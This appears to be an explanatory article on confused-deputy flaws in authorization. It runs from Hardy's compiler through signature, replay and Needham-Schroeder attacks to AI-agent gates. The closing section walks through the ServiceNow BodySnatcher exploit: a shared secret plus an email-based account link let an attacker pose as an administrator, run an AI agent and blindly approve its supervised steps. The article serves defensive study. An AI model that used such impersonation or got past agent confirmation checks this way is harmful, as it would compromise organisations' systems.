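# The confused deputy in agent authorization: why access decisions should rest on the authenticated channel, not on what a message says about itself

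## The confused deputy and the terms of access control

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. An attacker can do damage with an ordinary request, without breaking into the program or stealing its password. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. Many later examples come from the web. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) includes cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

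The confused deputy problem now also arises in AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Most agents are deputies because they need permissions to be useful and take requests from people and other programs. Whether an outsider can confuse an agent depends a good deal on how the surrounding system identifies who is making a request.

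### Hardy's compiler

The events took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before the paper, so around 1977. Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

The operating system protected files much as Unix does. A Fortran compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file for optional debugging output. The maintainers also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX called STAT. The compiler needed a permission for this that its users did not have, so the maintainers gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own home directory.

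SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The permission checks worked as designed, and nobody forged a credential or bypassed them. The compiler wrote its debugging output to the file the customer had named, which was the purpose of the feature. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, which it could, but nothing checked whether the customer could.

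Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need a change whenever someone added another. The output code was correct until the maintainers added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The system's general rule for opening files also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote it down, it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

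### A general definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the pattern a form that does not depend on compilers or files. Let a permission be a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, such as (write, BILL), and let Priv(p) be the set of permissions that belong to a party p. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a permission (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
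2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

The customer is U, the compiler is D, and the permission is (write, BILL). Read literally, though, the definition also covers the compiler's legitimate writes to STAT, because customers cannot write to that file but every run makes the compiler do so. Gallo's notion of a permission can separate the two cases, since Priv(U) may include operations that U is entitled to cause as well as those U performs directly. A customer is entitled to cause a new entry in the statistics but not the loss of the billing file. So applying the definition requires first deciding what each requester is entitled to cause, and in many real systems nobody has written that decision down.

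### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the authority of the customer who ran it to write debugging output and the authority of its license to write statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply to a given request.

Security researchers now call this arrangement ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro defined it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone with the right to pass. A program names an object and an operation, and the request succeeds if the program's permissions cover them. Their example is Unix file permissions, under which a program opening a file presents a name and no credential.

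The Tymshare maintainers first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program such as the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. An attempt to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The fix did not extend to these cases in any obvious way.

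Hardy's remedy was the capability. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. Unlike a file name, a capability both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT and use it only for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability to the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to supply.

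Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate capabilities can still go wrong if it tries each of them until one grants access. Rajani and colleagues proved, for a small formal programming language, that capabilities prevent many confused-deputy attacks, but not those in which the adversary influences the deputy's choice of target without giving it a reference.

### Who is asking, and how a gate can tell

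Many systems, including agents, rely on identity checks, which advocates of capabilities consider a weaker foundation. The owner of a resource keeps an access control list of who may use it, and some component checks each request against the list. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) laid out the terms for describing such systems.

A *principal* is a source of requests, in practice a person, program or organisation that can be given permissions. The component that allows or refuses a request is the *gate* (Lampson and colleagues call it a reference monitor). It depends on two separate operations. *Authentication* establishes which principal made the request, or in their phrase, "Who said this?" *Authorization* determines whether that principal may do what it requested. If authentication identifies the wrong principal, the gate can reach a bad decision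 even when it carries out authorization correctly.

A person's request always reaches a program through something in between, such as a keyboard and a wire, a network connection, or an encrypted message. Lampson and colleagues call each of these a *channel*. The gate has to work out which principal is responsible for a request from the channel it arrives on. If channel C "speaks for" principal A, the gate may treat any statement that arrives on C as a statement by A. For example, the channel from a terminal speaks for the user at that terminal. Some channels are more secure than others, and the 1992 paper warns that a bare network address is not very secure. For an agent, the channel is usually a network connection or a logged-in session, and its value to the gate depends on which identities some component has verified for its two ends.

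What arrives *on* the channel is another matter. The same logic has an operator for quotation, written A | B and read "A quoting B":

(A | B) says s ≡ A says (B says s)

The right-hand side does not establish that B said s, because, as Lampson and colleagues put it, "A could be mistaken or lying." To treat s as B's statement, the gate needs independent grounds for trusting A about B.

A *self-asserted field* is a part of a message whose value the sender chose and the receiver has not checked against anything independent. It can be a name in a greeting, a job title, an email address in a form, or a "sender" entry in a structured request between two programs. The value may be true, but an impostor can fill it in exactly as an honest sender would, so it cannot help the receiver tell them apart.

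Suppose a company runs an agent that answers staff questions in a chat system and can send out payslips. Someone posts a message claiming to be the head of payroll and asking for everyone's March payslips to be sent to an address in the text. The message comes from a contractor's account, which is logged in to the chat platform. The contractor is the principal, the logged-in session is the channel, and the login was the authentication. The gate is the code that runs before the payroll tool and decides whether the payslips may be sent, and that decision is the authorization. The job title and the delivery address are self-asserted fields. The gate refuses the request if it checks the account's permissions. If it instead takes the title from the message and checks the head of payroll's permissions, it wrongly approves the request, even though the lookup itself works correctly.

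### Why agents are so often deputies

In a conventional application, a user logs in and the application checks that user's right to a particular page or record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that with an agent, the user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the final call may all be different parties. A valid credential identifies the calling software to the service, but it may provide no information about the person behind the task.

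Operators make the problem worse when they hand out credentials in advance. An agent cannot predict which tool or file a task will require, so operators are tempted to give it broad, standing access at the start, which then remains available for every later request. There are also many tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 of them, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

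An agent can receive requests from people who have not logged in. If it reads email, anyone who has the address can send it text, and some of that text may be worded as an instruction. An attack by this route is called prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), suggests that developers might do better to treat it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" than as a form of code injection, because language models have no built-in division between instructions and data. The model should therefore not control its own access. Surapani and colleagues likewise let the model propose a tool call but require other components to authenticate the principals and decide whether to allow it.

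Agents also take work from other agents. This is *delegation*, in which one principal acts for another within stated limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the recipient accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. In a variant, the agent without the permission launches a new agent and has it take the forbidden step. Longer delegation chains have more places where this can happen, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) counts every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy.

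### Wrong party or wrong permission

The payslip agent and Hardy's compiler both fit Gallo's definition, but they fail at different points. When U asks for (o, r), the gate should check whether (o, r) is in Priv(U).

The payslip gate tests the wrong party: it checks Priv(V), where V is the person whose title appears in the message. An agent can also get the recipient wrong. It may have good grounds to send a document to a colleague and still deliver it to a stranger, if it finds the colleague through a name or address that the stranger supplied.

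The customer at Tymshare ran the compiler under his own identity, and the mix-up arose because the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, Priv(D). Agents can cause the same mix-up. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) models permissions as a graph in which user A has a link to A's calendar but not to B's, while the agent has links of its own. An assistant that serves both users has links to both calendars. If A logs in properly and asks about B's appointments, a gate that checks only the assistant's links will let the answer through.

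Better authentication helps with the payslips, because the gate can take the requester from the logged-in session and the recipient from a verified record, without relying on the title or address in the message. It doesn't help with the calendars, where the login was valid but the gate checked the wrong party's permissions. Even so, a gate can't limit an agent to the requester's permissions until the requester's identity has been established.

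## What a signature proves and what it leaves to the sender

Programs that run with no person to log in often identify themselves with a digital signature. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check works on a stored copy as well as on a live connection, which suits agents because their messages may wait in a queue or pass through several other programs before a gate acts on them. But a successful check doesn't establish everything the gate's decision depends on.

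### What a valid signature establishes

*What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks in which some participants are dishonest, lists the properties of an ideal signature. Only participant *i* can create a new object with *i*'s valid signature. Anyone can forward that object unchanged, and any recipient can check who signed it and what it contains. A dishonest participant can sign any content under its own identity. Preventing the reuse of old messages requires a separate assumption that each session has a fresh identifier and that objects from other sessions never verify under it.

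A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these bytes at some time. If anyone changes a character afterward, the check fails. This protects the names in the message from alteration by others, but the key holder chose those names and can put another agent's name in the "from" field before signing. The key holder also chose the destination in the "to" field. The signature stays valid wherever the message goes next, and a year-old signature verifies as well as a new one.

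A principal can approve bytes by signing them without having written or understood them. Abadi and Needham (1996) warn in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* that a principal who signs material that is already encrypted may not know what it contains. In one of their examples, from the X.509 standard, the sender encrypts part of a message and then signs the whole. A third party could replace that signature with his own and pass the message on. The recipient might then think the third party knew a secret that he had never read.

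Some systems use a message authentication code instead of a signature. The sender and recipient share a secret key, and the sender computes the code from the message and that key. The code has the same limits as a signature, and it also can't prove to an outsider that the sender wrote the message, because the recipient could have produced the same code.

### A payments gate with a faulty rule

Suppose a company runs two agents, "billing" and "research", and puts a gate in front of its payment and reporting systems. It also runs a test copy of the gate that moves no real money. Both gates hold the public keys of both agents and apply the same policy. Billing may pay up to 10,000 through either gate. Research may only read reports, and the gate may send the reports research requests to the company archive and nowhere else.

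A message m has three fields, m.from, m.action and m.to, and a signature that covers all of them. The "to" field names the place the request is meant for: the gate that should make a payment, or the archive that should receive a report. Each gate allows m if:

1. the signature on m verifies under any registered key; and
2. the policy permits (m.from, m.action, m.to).

Three messages get through the live gate that should not.

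| | Signed by | from | action | to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | research | billing | pay 8,000 | live gate | The live gate pays |
| 2 | billing | billing | pay 5,000 | test gate | Someone forwards it to the live gate, which pays |
| 3 | research | research | read the March report | archive | The live gate sends the report to another address |

In message 1, the research agent writes "billing" in the "from" field and signs with its own key. The gate tries the registered keys and finds that research's key matches the signature. In line 2, it looks up what billing is allowed to do. Billing is allowed to pay 8,000, so the payment goes out. The fault is in line 1, which accepts any registered key and doesn't keep a record of whose key matched. The payslip gate made the same mistake when it checked the permissions of the person named in the text, but here a correct signature check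 comes first.

The billing agent wrote message 2 for a trial run, and every field is accurate. Anyone who obtains a copy can forward it with its signature intact. Line 1 gives the right answer, but line 2 doesn't, because the live gate looks up whether billing may pay through the *test* gate and never compares m.to with its own name.

Message 3 also passes line 1 correctly, since the research agent signed the request in its own name. Line 2 approves the archive as a destination, but the delivery code then takes an address from another part of the request, and that address belongs to someone else. Line 2 fails again, this time because it approves a name without checking that the delivery address belongs to the same party. Extending the signature to cover the address would not help, because the research agent chose both the name and the address.

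### Looking up the key of the named sender

The obvious repair to line 1 is to have the gate look up the key registered for m.from and check the signature under that key alone. Message 1 now fails, because research's signature does not verify under billing's key. Messages 2 and 3 still pass, because the named sender did sign both. To catch them, the gate has to compare them with facts outside the message, namely its own identity and the verified identity of whoever is at the delivery address.

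The repair depends on two conditions. Each key must belong to only one agent, because the gate cannot tell billing from research if they share a key. The record of which key belongs to which agent must also come from a source the sender does not control. If the gate took the key from the message itself, the research agent could send its own key with billing's name.

*Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second condition. The protocol carries messages between agents in different organisations. Each agent has an address like an email address, and the server for the sender's domain signs the message. The message also includes the location of the public key in the domain name system. An attacker with its own domain could therefore point to its own valid key while writing another domain in the sender's address. To prevent this, the receiving server requires the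 key's domain to match the one in the sender's address.

Qiu and colleagues tested the check by having evil.example sign a message in the name of noats.example, which reproduces message 1 on a working system. The receiver rejected the message in all three runs, and they report that it would have accepted it without the domain comparison. The receiver also rejected the other seven kinds of hostile message they tested. They note that these results show only that the implementation handles these inputs as designed.

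The signature in this protocol identifies only a domain, so the recipient has to trust the domain's server to name the individual agent correctly. If the billing and research agents belonged to one company, the same key would sign for both, and a recipient elsewhere would depend on the company's server to log each agent in correctly and keep the two apart.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, the gate identifies each user by their secret key rather than by the "from" field. Users send an authentication code with every message. Claiming in the message body that the owner has approved an action does not change permissions. The first verified message also ties the session to its user, and the gate rejects messages to that session from anyone else.

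In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) moves the check to the moment of signing. Agents hold no signing keys. They write the "from" field themselves and submit the message to a separate signing service, which signs only if the field matches the identity of the program making the request. A recipient can then rely on the field if the signing service is honest and nobody has stolen its key.

The recipient's name needs separate checks. In Qiu and colleagues' protocol, a receiving server refuses messages addressed to other domains, which would stop message 2 between two organisations. The sending server finds the receiving server by looking up the domain in the "to" field, then checks that server's certificate. The address therefore comes from the name the sender signed, as message 3 requires, although the designers have to assume that the domain name system and the certificate authorities are trustworthy.

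Two recent proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, treat such confusions as a general problem in agent protocols. Okutomi calls it "context diversion" when a verifier accepts valid cryptographic material for a different service, actor or target than intended. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, points out that claims about a user's authority, an agent's identity and the state of a session need different verifiers and freshness guarantees. A single "verified" label on a message hides these differences.

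### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Protocol designers ran into the problem of message 2 long before agents existed. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a paper on authentication in computer networks, which Paulson (2022) calls a classic in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*. One of their protocols lets two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity with public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with A's public key, but only A can decrypt it.

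The protocol also uses nonces, which are random numbers that a party generates for a single run. Write {x}_B for x encrypted with B's public key. Once both parties have each other's public keys, the protocol has three steps:

1. A → B: {Na, A}_B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}_A
3. A → B: {Nb}_B

A sends B a nonce Na and A's name, encrypted so that only B can read them. When Na comes back, A should therefore know that B is present. B's reply also contains a nonce Nb, which only A can read, and its return should prove to B that A is present.

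Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* shows that the second conclusion does not follow. The intruder, I, is a legitimate user with its own key, and the attack begins when A chooses to talk to it.

1. A → I: {Na, A}_I. A opens an ordinary session with I.
2. I → B: {Na, A}_B. I decrypts the message, encrypts it again for B and poses as A.
3. B → I: {Na, Nb}_A. B answers "A". I intercepts the answer but cannot read it.
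4. I → A: {Na, Nb}_A. I passes B's answer to A unchanged, as if it were I's own.
5. A → I: {Nb}_I. A finds the nonce it expected and returns the other one.
6. I → B: {Nb}_B. B concludes that it is talking to A.

Nobody broke the encryption, and both nonces were new. The intruder needed Nb, which only A could extract, and A extracted it because the message looked like the next step of its session with the intruder. A is a confused deputy under Gallo's definition because, at the intruder's request, it decrypted an answer from B that the intruder could not decrypt.

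Lowe's repair adds B's name to the encrypted part of the second message, which becomes {Na, Nb, B}_A. When the intruder I passes this message on to A, A expects an answer from I, finds B's name instead and stops. The original messages carried both parties' names in plain text outside the encryption, where the intruder could rewrite them.

The flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, and a proof of the protocol's correctness had been published. Lowe used FDR, a program that compares all the sequences of events a model can produce with those a specification allows. FDR confirmed that A could be sure B was taking part, but it also found a sequence in which B was wrong about whether A was taking part. In the repaired protocol, it found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply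 an attack on that small one.

### Abadi and Needham's advice to name the principals

Lowe's repair follows a rule from Abadi and Needham, who collected design principles that would have prevented known errors. Their first principle is that a message's meaning should depend only on its content. If the recipient has to infer part of the meaning from context, an attacker may be able to move the message to a context where it means something else. Their third principle applies this to identities. When a principal's identity is essential to the meaning, "it is prudent to mention the principal's name explicitly in the message."

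Their first example is a key-exchange protocol by Denning and Sacco. A chooses a key Kab for a conversation with B, adds a timestamp Ta, signs the two together and encrypts the result for B. Write [x]_A for x signed by A. The central part of the message is

{[Kab, Ta]_A}_B

The signature was supposed to show that the key came from A, and the encryption that A meant it for B. But B can remove the encryption, keep the signed part and encrypt it for a third party C:

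{[Kab, Ta]_A}_C

C finds A's signature on a recent timestamp and believes A has proposed a key for a private conversation. B also knows the key, so B can pose as A and read what C sends while the timestamp remains valid. Abadi and Needham fix this by having A sign both names along with the key and the time, as [A, B, Kab, Ta]_A. C would then see that A intended the key for B.

In a second example, from Woo and Lam, a missing name causes an error like the one in message 1. To check whether A is present, B sends a random challenge, which A should return encrypted under a key that A shares with a trusted server. B cannot check the answer alone, so it forwards the answer with A's name to the server, which decrypts it and sends back the result. An attacker C opens two sessions with B at once, one as itself and one as A. In its own session, C returns the challenge that B intended for A, encrypted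 under C's key. The server decrypts this answer and sends the challenge back to B without a name. B recognises the challenge it sent to A and concludes that A is present, although the answer was encrypted under C's key. The attack fails if the server includes the name of the party whose key it used.

An early version of SSL, Netscape's protocol for secure web connections, had the same weakness. The client proved its identity by signing a challenge from the server. Abadi and Needham leave the attack as an exercise. In one answer, a hostile server waits for a client to connect, then opens its own connection to an honest server and passes that server's challenge to the client. The client signs it, the hostile server relays the signature, and the honest server mistakes the hostile server for the client. In the repaired version, the client signs both parties' names and the session key along with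 the challenge.

This advice is consistent with the rule that a gate should not trust names in messages, because Abadi and Needham put the names inside the signature so that the recipient can compare them with information it already has. C can compare B's name with its own and find that they differ. Message 2 in the payments example already follows the advice, since billing signed the words "test gate". The live gate pays anyway because it looks that name up in a table of permissions instead of comparing it with its own name.

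### Signed mail encrypted again for a new reader

Five years later, most standards for secure email still had the flaw that Abadi and Needham had described in Denning and Sacco's protocol. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, examined the common practice of signing a message and then encrypting it. For example, Alice signs a message and encrypts it for Bob. Bob decrypts it and encrypts the signed message again for Charlie. Charlie sees Alice's valid signature on a message encrypted with his key and assumes that she wrote to him. Davis calls this "surreptitious forwarding".

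The damage depends on the message. If it reads "I.O.U. $10K", Charlie holds a signed promise that Alice made to Bob. If it contains a confidential sales plan and Charlie works for a competitor, Alice's signature makes her look like the source of the leak. Alice gets the guarantees she expects when she sends the message, because her signature proves her authorship and only Bob can decrypt it. Charlie knows who wrote the message but not who encrypted it, so he cannot tell how many people have handled it. Davis argues that ordinary users expect the guarantees of a secret key shared by two people. With such a key, the recipient can assume that the author sent him the message and that nobody else has read it.

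According to Davis, who asked several committee members, the working groups behind these standards discussed the problem but did not fix it. They reasoned that a sender could always write the recipient's name into the text, and that an opening such as "Dear Bob" would usually reveal that a message had been forwarded. The group behind PEM, an early internet standard for secure mail, also considered forwarding a kind of replay, which it thought no mail system could prevent. The groups working on XML, a format for structured documents, wanted to supply only basic operations and leave it to higher-level standards to specify how to combine them safely.

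Later standards may have left messages open to forwarding partly because an earlier repair was misunderstood. In 1990 I'Anson and Mitchell corrected the X.509 message format by having the sender sign before encrypting and include the recipient's name in the signed part. Without the name, the format would still have been open to forwarding, but their text attributed the improvement to the order of the operations. Later standards adopted the order and left out the name. Davis suggests that a clearer explanation would have led the designers of those standards to use the operations correctly.

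Davis proposes five repairs, each of which ties the signature and the encryption together:

- sign the recipient's name with the message;
- include the sender's name in the encrypted text, when the sender encrypts first and signs afterwards;
- include both names;
- sign the message again after encrypting it;
- encrypt the message again after signing the encrypted version.

He considers the first option the simplest. It adds no cryptographic operation, but the standards would need an agreed place for the name where software could find it. Signing again is much slower but fits the existing mail formats. Alice signs the message, encrypts it for Bob, and then signs the encrypted version together with a digest of Bob's key, so Bob can see that the person who wrote the message also encrypted it for him.

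None of these works unless the recipient's software requires the proof and warns the user when it is missing. The MOSS mail standard, for example, let senders sign the message header, which contains the list of recipients, but did not require them to. Bob had to read the signed header to learn whether Alice had written to him, and he would probably not notice if there was no signed header.

Two people who replied to Davis on cryptography mailing lists accepted that the attack worked but disagreed with his account of the fault. One, signing as derek (2001), thought the cryptography was sound but mail programs used it wrongly. In his view, putting the "To" and "Cc" fields inside the signed part would be enough to fix this. Kaufman (2001), in *crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, objected that Lotus Notes already signed the sender, recipients, subject and time, and had done so since before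 most of the standards existed. He called the problem a flaw in "cryptographic engineering". Both describe signatures that cover the recipient's name, so the disagreement is mainly about where to place the blame.

Davis exempts protocols that set up a live session, such as TLS, because their designers had dealt with the identities of the two ends. The flaw affected files and one-way messages, which have no session to rely on. Many messages between agents also lack one. In Qiu and colleagues' protocol, for instance, a message can wait in an inbox until the recipient's agent comes back online, long after the connection that delivered it has closed.

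### Old messages with valid signatures

Suppose the billing agent sends the live gate a genuine order for 5,000, and someone records it and sends it again. The signature verifies under billing's key and the "to" field names the right gate, so the company pays twice. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes the same attack on agents that pass parts of a task to one another, and states that checking signatures cannot detect it because the repeated message has a valid signature.

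The recipient therefore has to remember what it has already done. In that paper's protocol, an agent records the task number and step number of each message it accepts and carries out each step at most once. Each message also has a deadline, after which the agent can delete the record because it would reject any later copy as expired.

A dishonest signer can get around such a record by sending different versions of the same step to two agents who haven't seen each other's copies. The protocol cannot prevent this, but an auditor who later obtains both versions can show that the same sender signed two conflicting statements. The messages can serve as evidence because their signatures remain valid no matter who forwards them.

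Most of the other designs combine a timestamp with a nonce. *aiAuthZ* accepts a message only if its timestamp falls within a window, 300 seconds by default, and its nonce is new. The gate checks and records the nonce in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together cannot both get through. Qiu and colleagues' design accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds old or 60 seconds ahead, and remembers each pair of sender and nonce during that time. If this memory is full, the server returns a temporary error instead of accepting the message unchecked.

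The signature or authentication code has to cover both the timestamp and the nonce. Otherwise, Abadi and Needham explain, an attacker could attach a new timestamp to an old message. They also warn that a gate that relies on timestamps has to trust clocks. A recipient whose clock is slow may accept an expired message. A sender whose clock is fast signs requests with future timestamps, and an attacker can save one and use it when that time arrives. The 60-second limit on future timestamps largely prevents this.

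Ghosh tested how well different checks stop repeated messages, using 50 messages in five groups of ten, including copies sent to a different recipient and copies sent after the recipient had restarted. A check of the signature alone accepted all 50. A model of uAgents, an agent framework that includes the intended recipient in the signed envelope, stopped the ten sent to the wrong recipient and accepted the other 40. A model of a web standard for signed requests, with a time window and a record of nonces, accepted 20. Ten of those arrived after a restart had erased the nonce record, which the recipient kept only in memory. Ghosh's own protocol accepted none. He built the models from the published specifications and did not run the actual software, so some products may behave differently.

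## Support assistants that took identity from the message: the ServiceNow flaw

An access check can distinguish two agents only if each has its own secret. ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use for internal services such as IT support, shipped a product in which every customer had the same secret for connecting outside agents. Anyone who knew the secret could act as any user by supplying that user's email address. Aaron Costello, who leads security research at the software security company AppOmni, found the flaw in October 2025 and called it BodySnatcher. It is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-12420.

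### How an outside chat reaches a ServiceNow account

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's chatbot. It works out what a user wants and starts a matching "topic", a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, for example to reset a password or file a support ticket. A topic can only follow the paths its developer defined.

Employees can also use Virtual Agent from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Software called an integration sends their messages in requests to the Virtual Agent API, which all integrations share. Each request identifies a "provider", a record in the customer's copy of ServiceNow that specifies how to authenticate the integration and read its messages.

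The providers in this case relied on a static secret for authentication, in effect a password for the integration. Authentication showed that the sender knew the secret, but not which employee had typed the message. To identify the employee, a separate feature called automatic linking used a script to match the outside user to a ServiceNow account. Virtual Agent then handled the conversation with that account's permissions.

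In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the integration I is quoting a user U:

I says (U says s)

The secret supports only the outer statement. ServiceNow might reasonably accept the inner statement from a company's Slack integration if Slack has logged the employee in and nobody else holds the secret.

### One secret for every customer

Costello traced the flaw to Now Assist AI Agents, a ServiceNow application for running AI agents. Version 5.0.24 introduced new providers so that outside agents could communicate with ServiceNow's own. These providers used the same secret at every customer, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer where the providers were active, so a valid secret proved only that the sender knew it.

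The secret alone gave its holder little power, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as an unauthenticated outsider. The account-linking script removed that limit. It took an email address from the request body and, if the address matched an existing account, linked the sender to that account without requiring a password or any other proof.

The email address was self-asserted, and it was weak evidence of identity because a person's colleagues and correspondents usually know it. A signed login token does not make an email address reliable if the user could choose it, and a display name is no better. Many companies require single sign-on, where employees log in through one central service, and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires further proof such as a code from a phone. Neither protected them here, because the attacker's request never went through the login page.

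### From a chat message to an administrator account

At first, Costello could do little with a stolen identity. He showed that an attacker could write to a human support worker in an administrator's name and request an account for a supposed contractor. But the attacker would not see the reply, because the provider sent all replies to an address fixed in its settings.

The flaw became serious when Costello found that the same route could start AI agents. ServiceNow's separate interface for requests from outside agents required a login. Costello read the interface's code and found that it converted each request into the Virtual Agent format, with a topic that ran AI agents, and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. An attacker could therefore bypass the login by naming that topic in a request to the Virtual Agent API.

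Costello found that an agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the calling user had the necessary permissions. The "calling user" was whoever owned the email address in the request. According to AppOmni, the general belief had been that someone first had to deploy the agent to a suitable chat channel.

His demonstration used an example agent that ServiceNow shipped with the application. The agent could create records in any table of the customer's database, including the tables of users and their roles. The agent and the administrator role each had the same identifier at every customer, so an attacker could prepare the request without seeing the target's system.

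Costello posed as an administrator and told the agent to create a user and then make that user an administrator. He could not see the agent's replies, so he would not have learned the new user's identifier. He therefore put both steps in one request, so that the agent could carry the identifier from the first step to the second.

ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creation tool to "supervised", which meant it needed confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the agent's requests for confirmation, but he could guess when it would make them. He waited a few seconds and sent an approval, then did the same for the second step. He then used the ordinary "Forgot password" page to set a password for the new account and logged in as an administrator.

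The supervision failed because the agent accepted confirmation through the same channel as the request. If it had asked the administrator in a logged-in ServiceNow session, the question would have gone to someone other than the requester.

ServiceNow made the same mistake as the payslip agent by checking the permissions of the person named in the message. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), instead classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label fits the example agent, which could write to any table. But according to the entry's description, an attacker could do whatever the impersonated user was allowed to do. Giving the agent fewer privileges would have reduced the damage, but ServiceNow would have been no better able to tell who was asking.

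### Severity, affected versions and the fix

The CVE Program rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Attackers could exploit it over a network, without an account and without any action by the victim. The CVE catalogue and AppOmni differ slightly on which versions are affected.

| Application | Affected, according to AppOmni | Affected, according to the CVE Program | First fixed versions |
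|---|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17; 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.0.26 to 5.1.17; 5.0.26 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18; 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | up to 3.15.1; 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | before 3.15.2; before 4.0.4 | 3.15.2; 4.0.4 |

Only AppOmni lists versions 5.0.24 and 5.0.25 of Now Assist AI Agents as affected, which fits its finding that the new providers arrived in 5.0.24. The catalogue's ranges also overlap. Read literally, its second range for that application includes 5.1.18, which AppOmni and ServiceNow both list as a fixed version.

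AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers. The public catalogue entry followed on 12 January 2026. Until then, The Stack reported, ServiceNow kept its short advisory on a customer portal. The company told Costello it had waited to give customers who ran the software on their own machines time to update. There was a case for the delay, since attackers can also study a public notice, but security staff without access to the portal were less likely to hear about the problem.

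According to Costello, ServiceNow immediately replaced the providers' credentials, which made the known secret useless, and removed the example agent he had used. He called these "point-in-time fixes" because customers could still build equally powerful agents or configure their own providers in the same way. He does not say whether each customer now has a different secret or whether ServiceNow changed the linking rule for these providers.

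Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the October fix. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) quotes a company statement that it was "unaware" of any exploitation against its customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also entered "none" for exploitation in the catalogue on 14 January. The first two reports rely on ServiceNow's own statements, and an attacker would have acted under a real user's name, which could make an intrusion harder to recognise afterwards.

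### Would AppOmni's remedies have been enough?

AppOmni's main recommendation is to require MFA when a provider links an outside user to an account. Costello argues that this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. That seems right for the attack he demonstrated, because he needed only the administrator's email address and would not have had the code from the administrator's phone.

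Costello warns that changing the account-linking setting is not enough, because the linking script must also issue the challenge and check the answer. The proof that Alice passed the challenge then needs to be tied to a particular conversation or to an identifier that the sender cannot choose. If the provider instead recognised her later messages by an email address in the request, an attacker with the secret could wait until she had linked her account and then write in her name.

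A different secret for each customer would have helped less. A secret learned at one company would not have worked at another, and ServiceNow could have replaced a leaked one without disturbing other customers. But anyone who held a company's secret could still have impersonated every user there. That might include a dishonest employee who had set up the integration, or a thief who had broken into the outside service. AppOmni similarly says that even a complex secret does not protect against theft or a compromised supplier.

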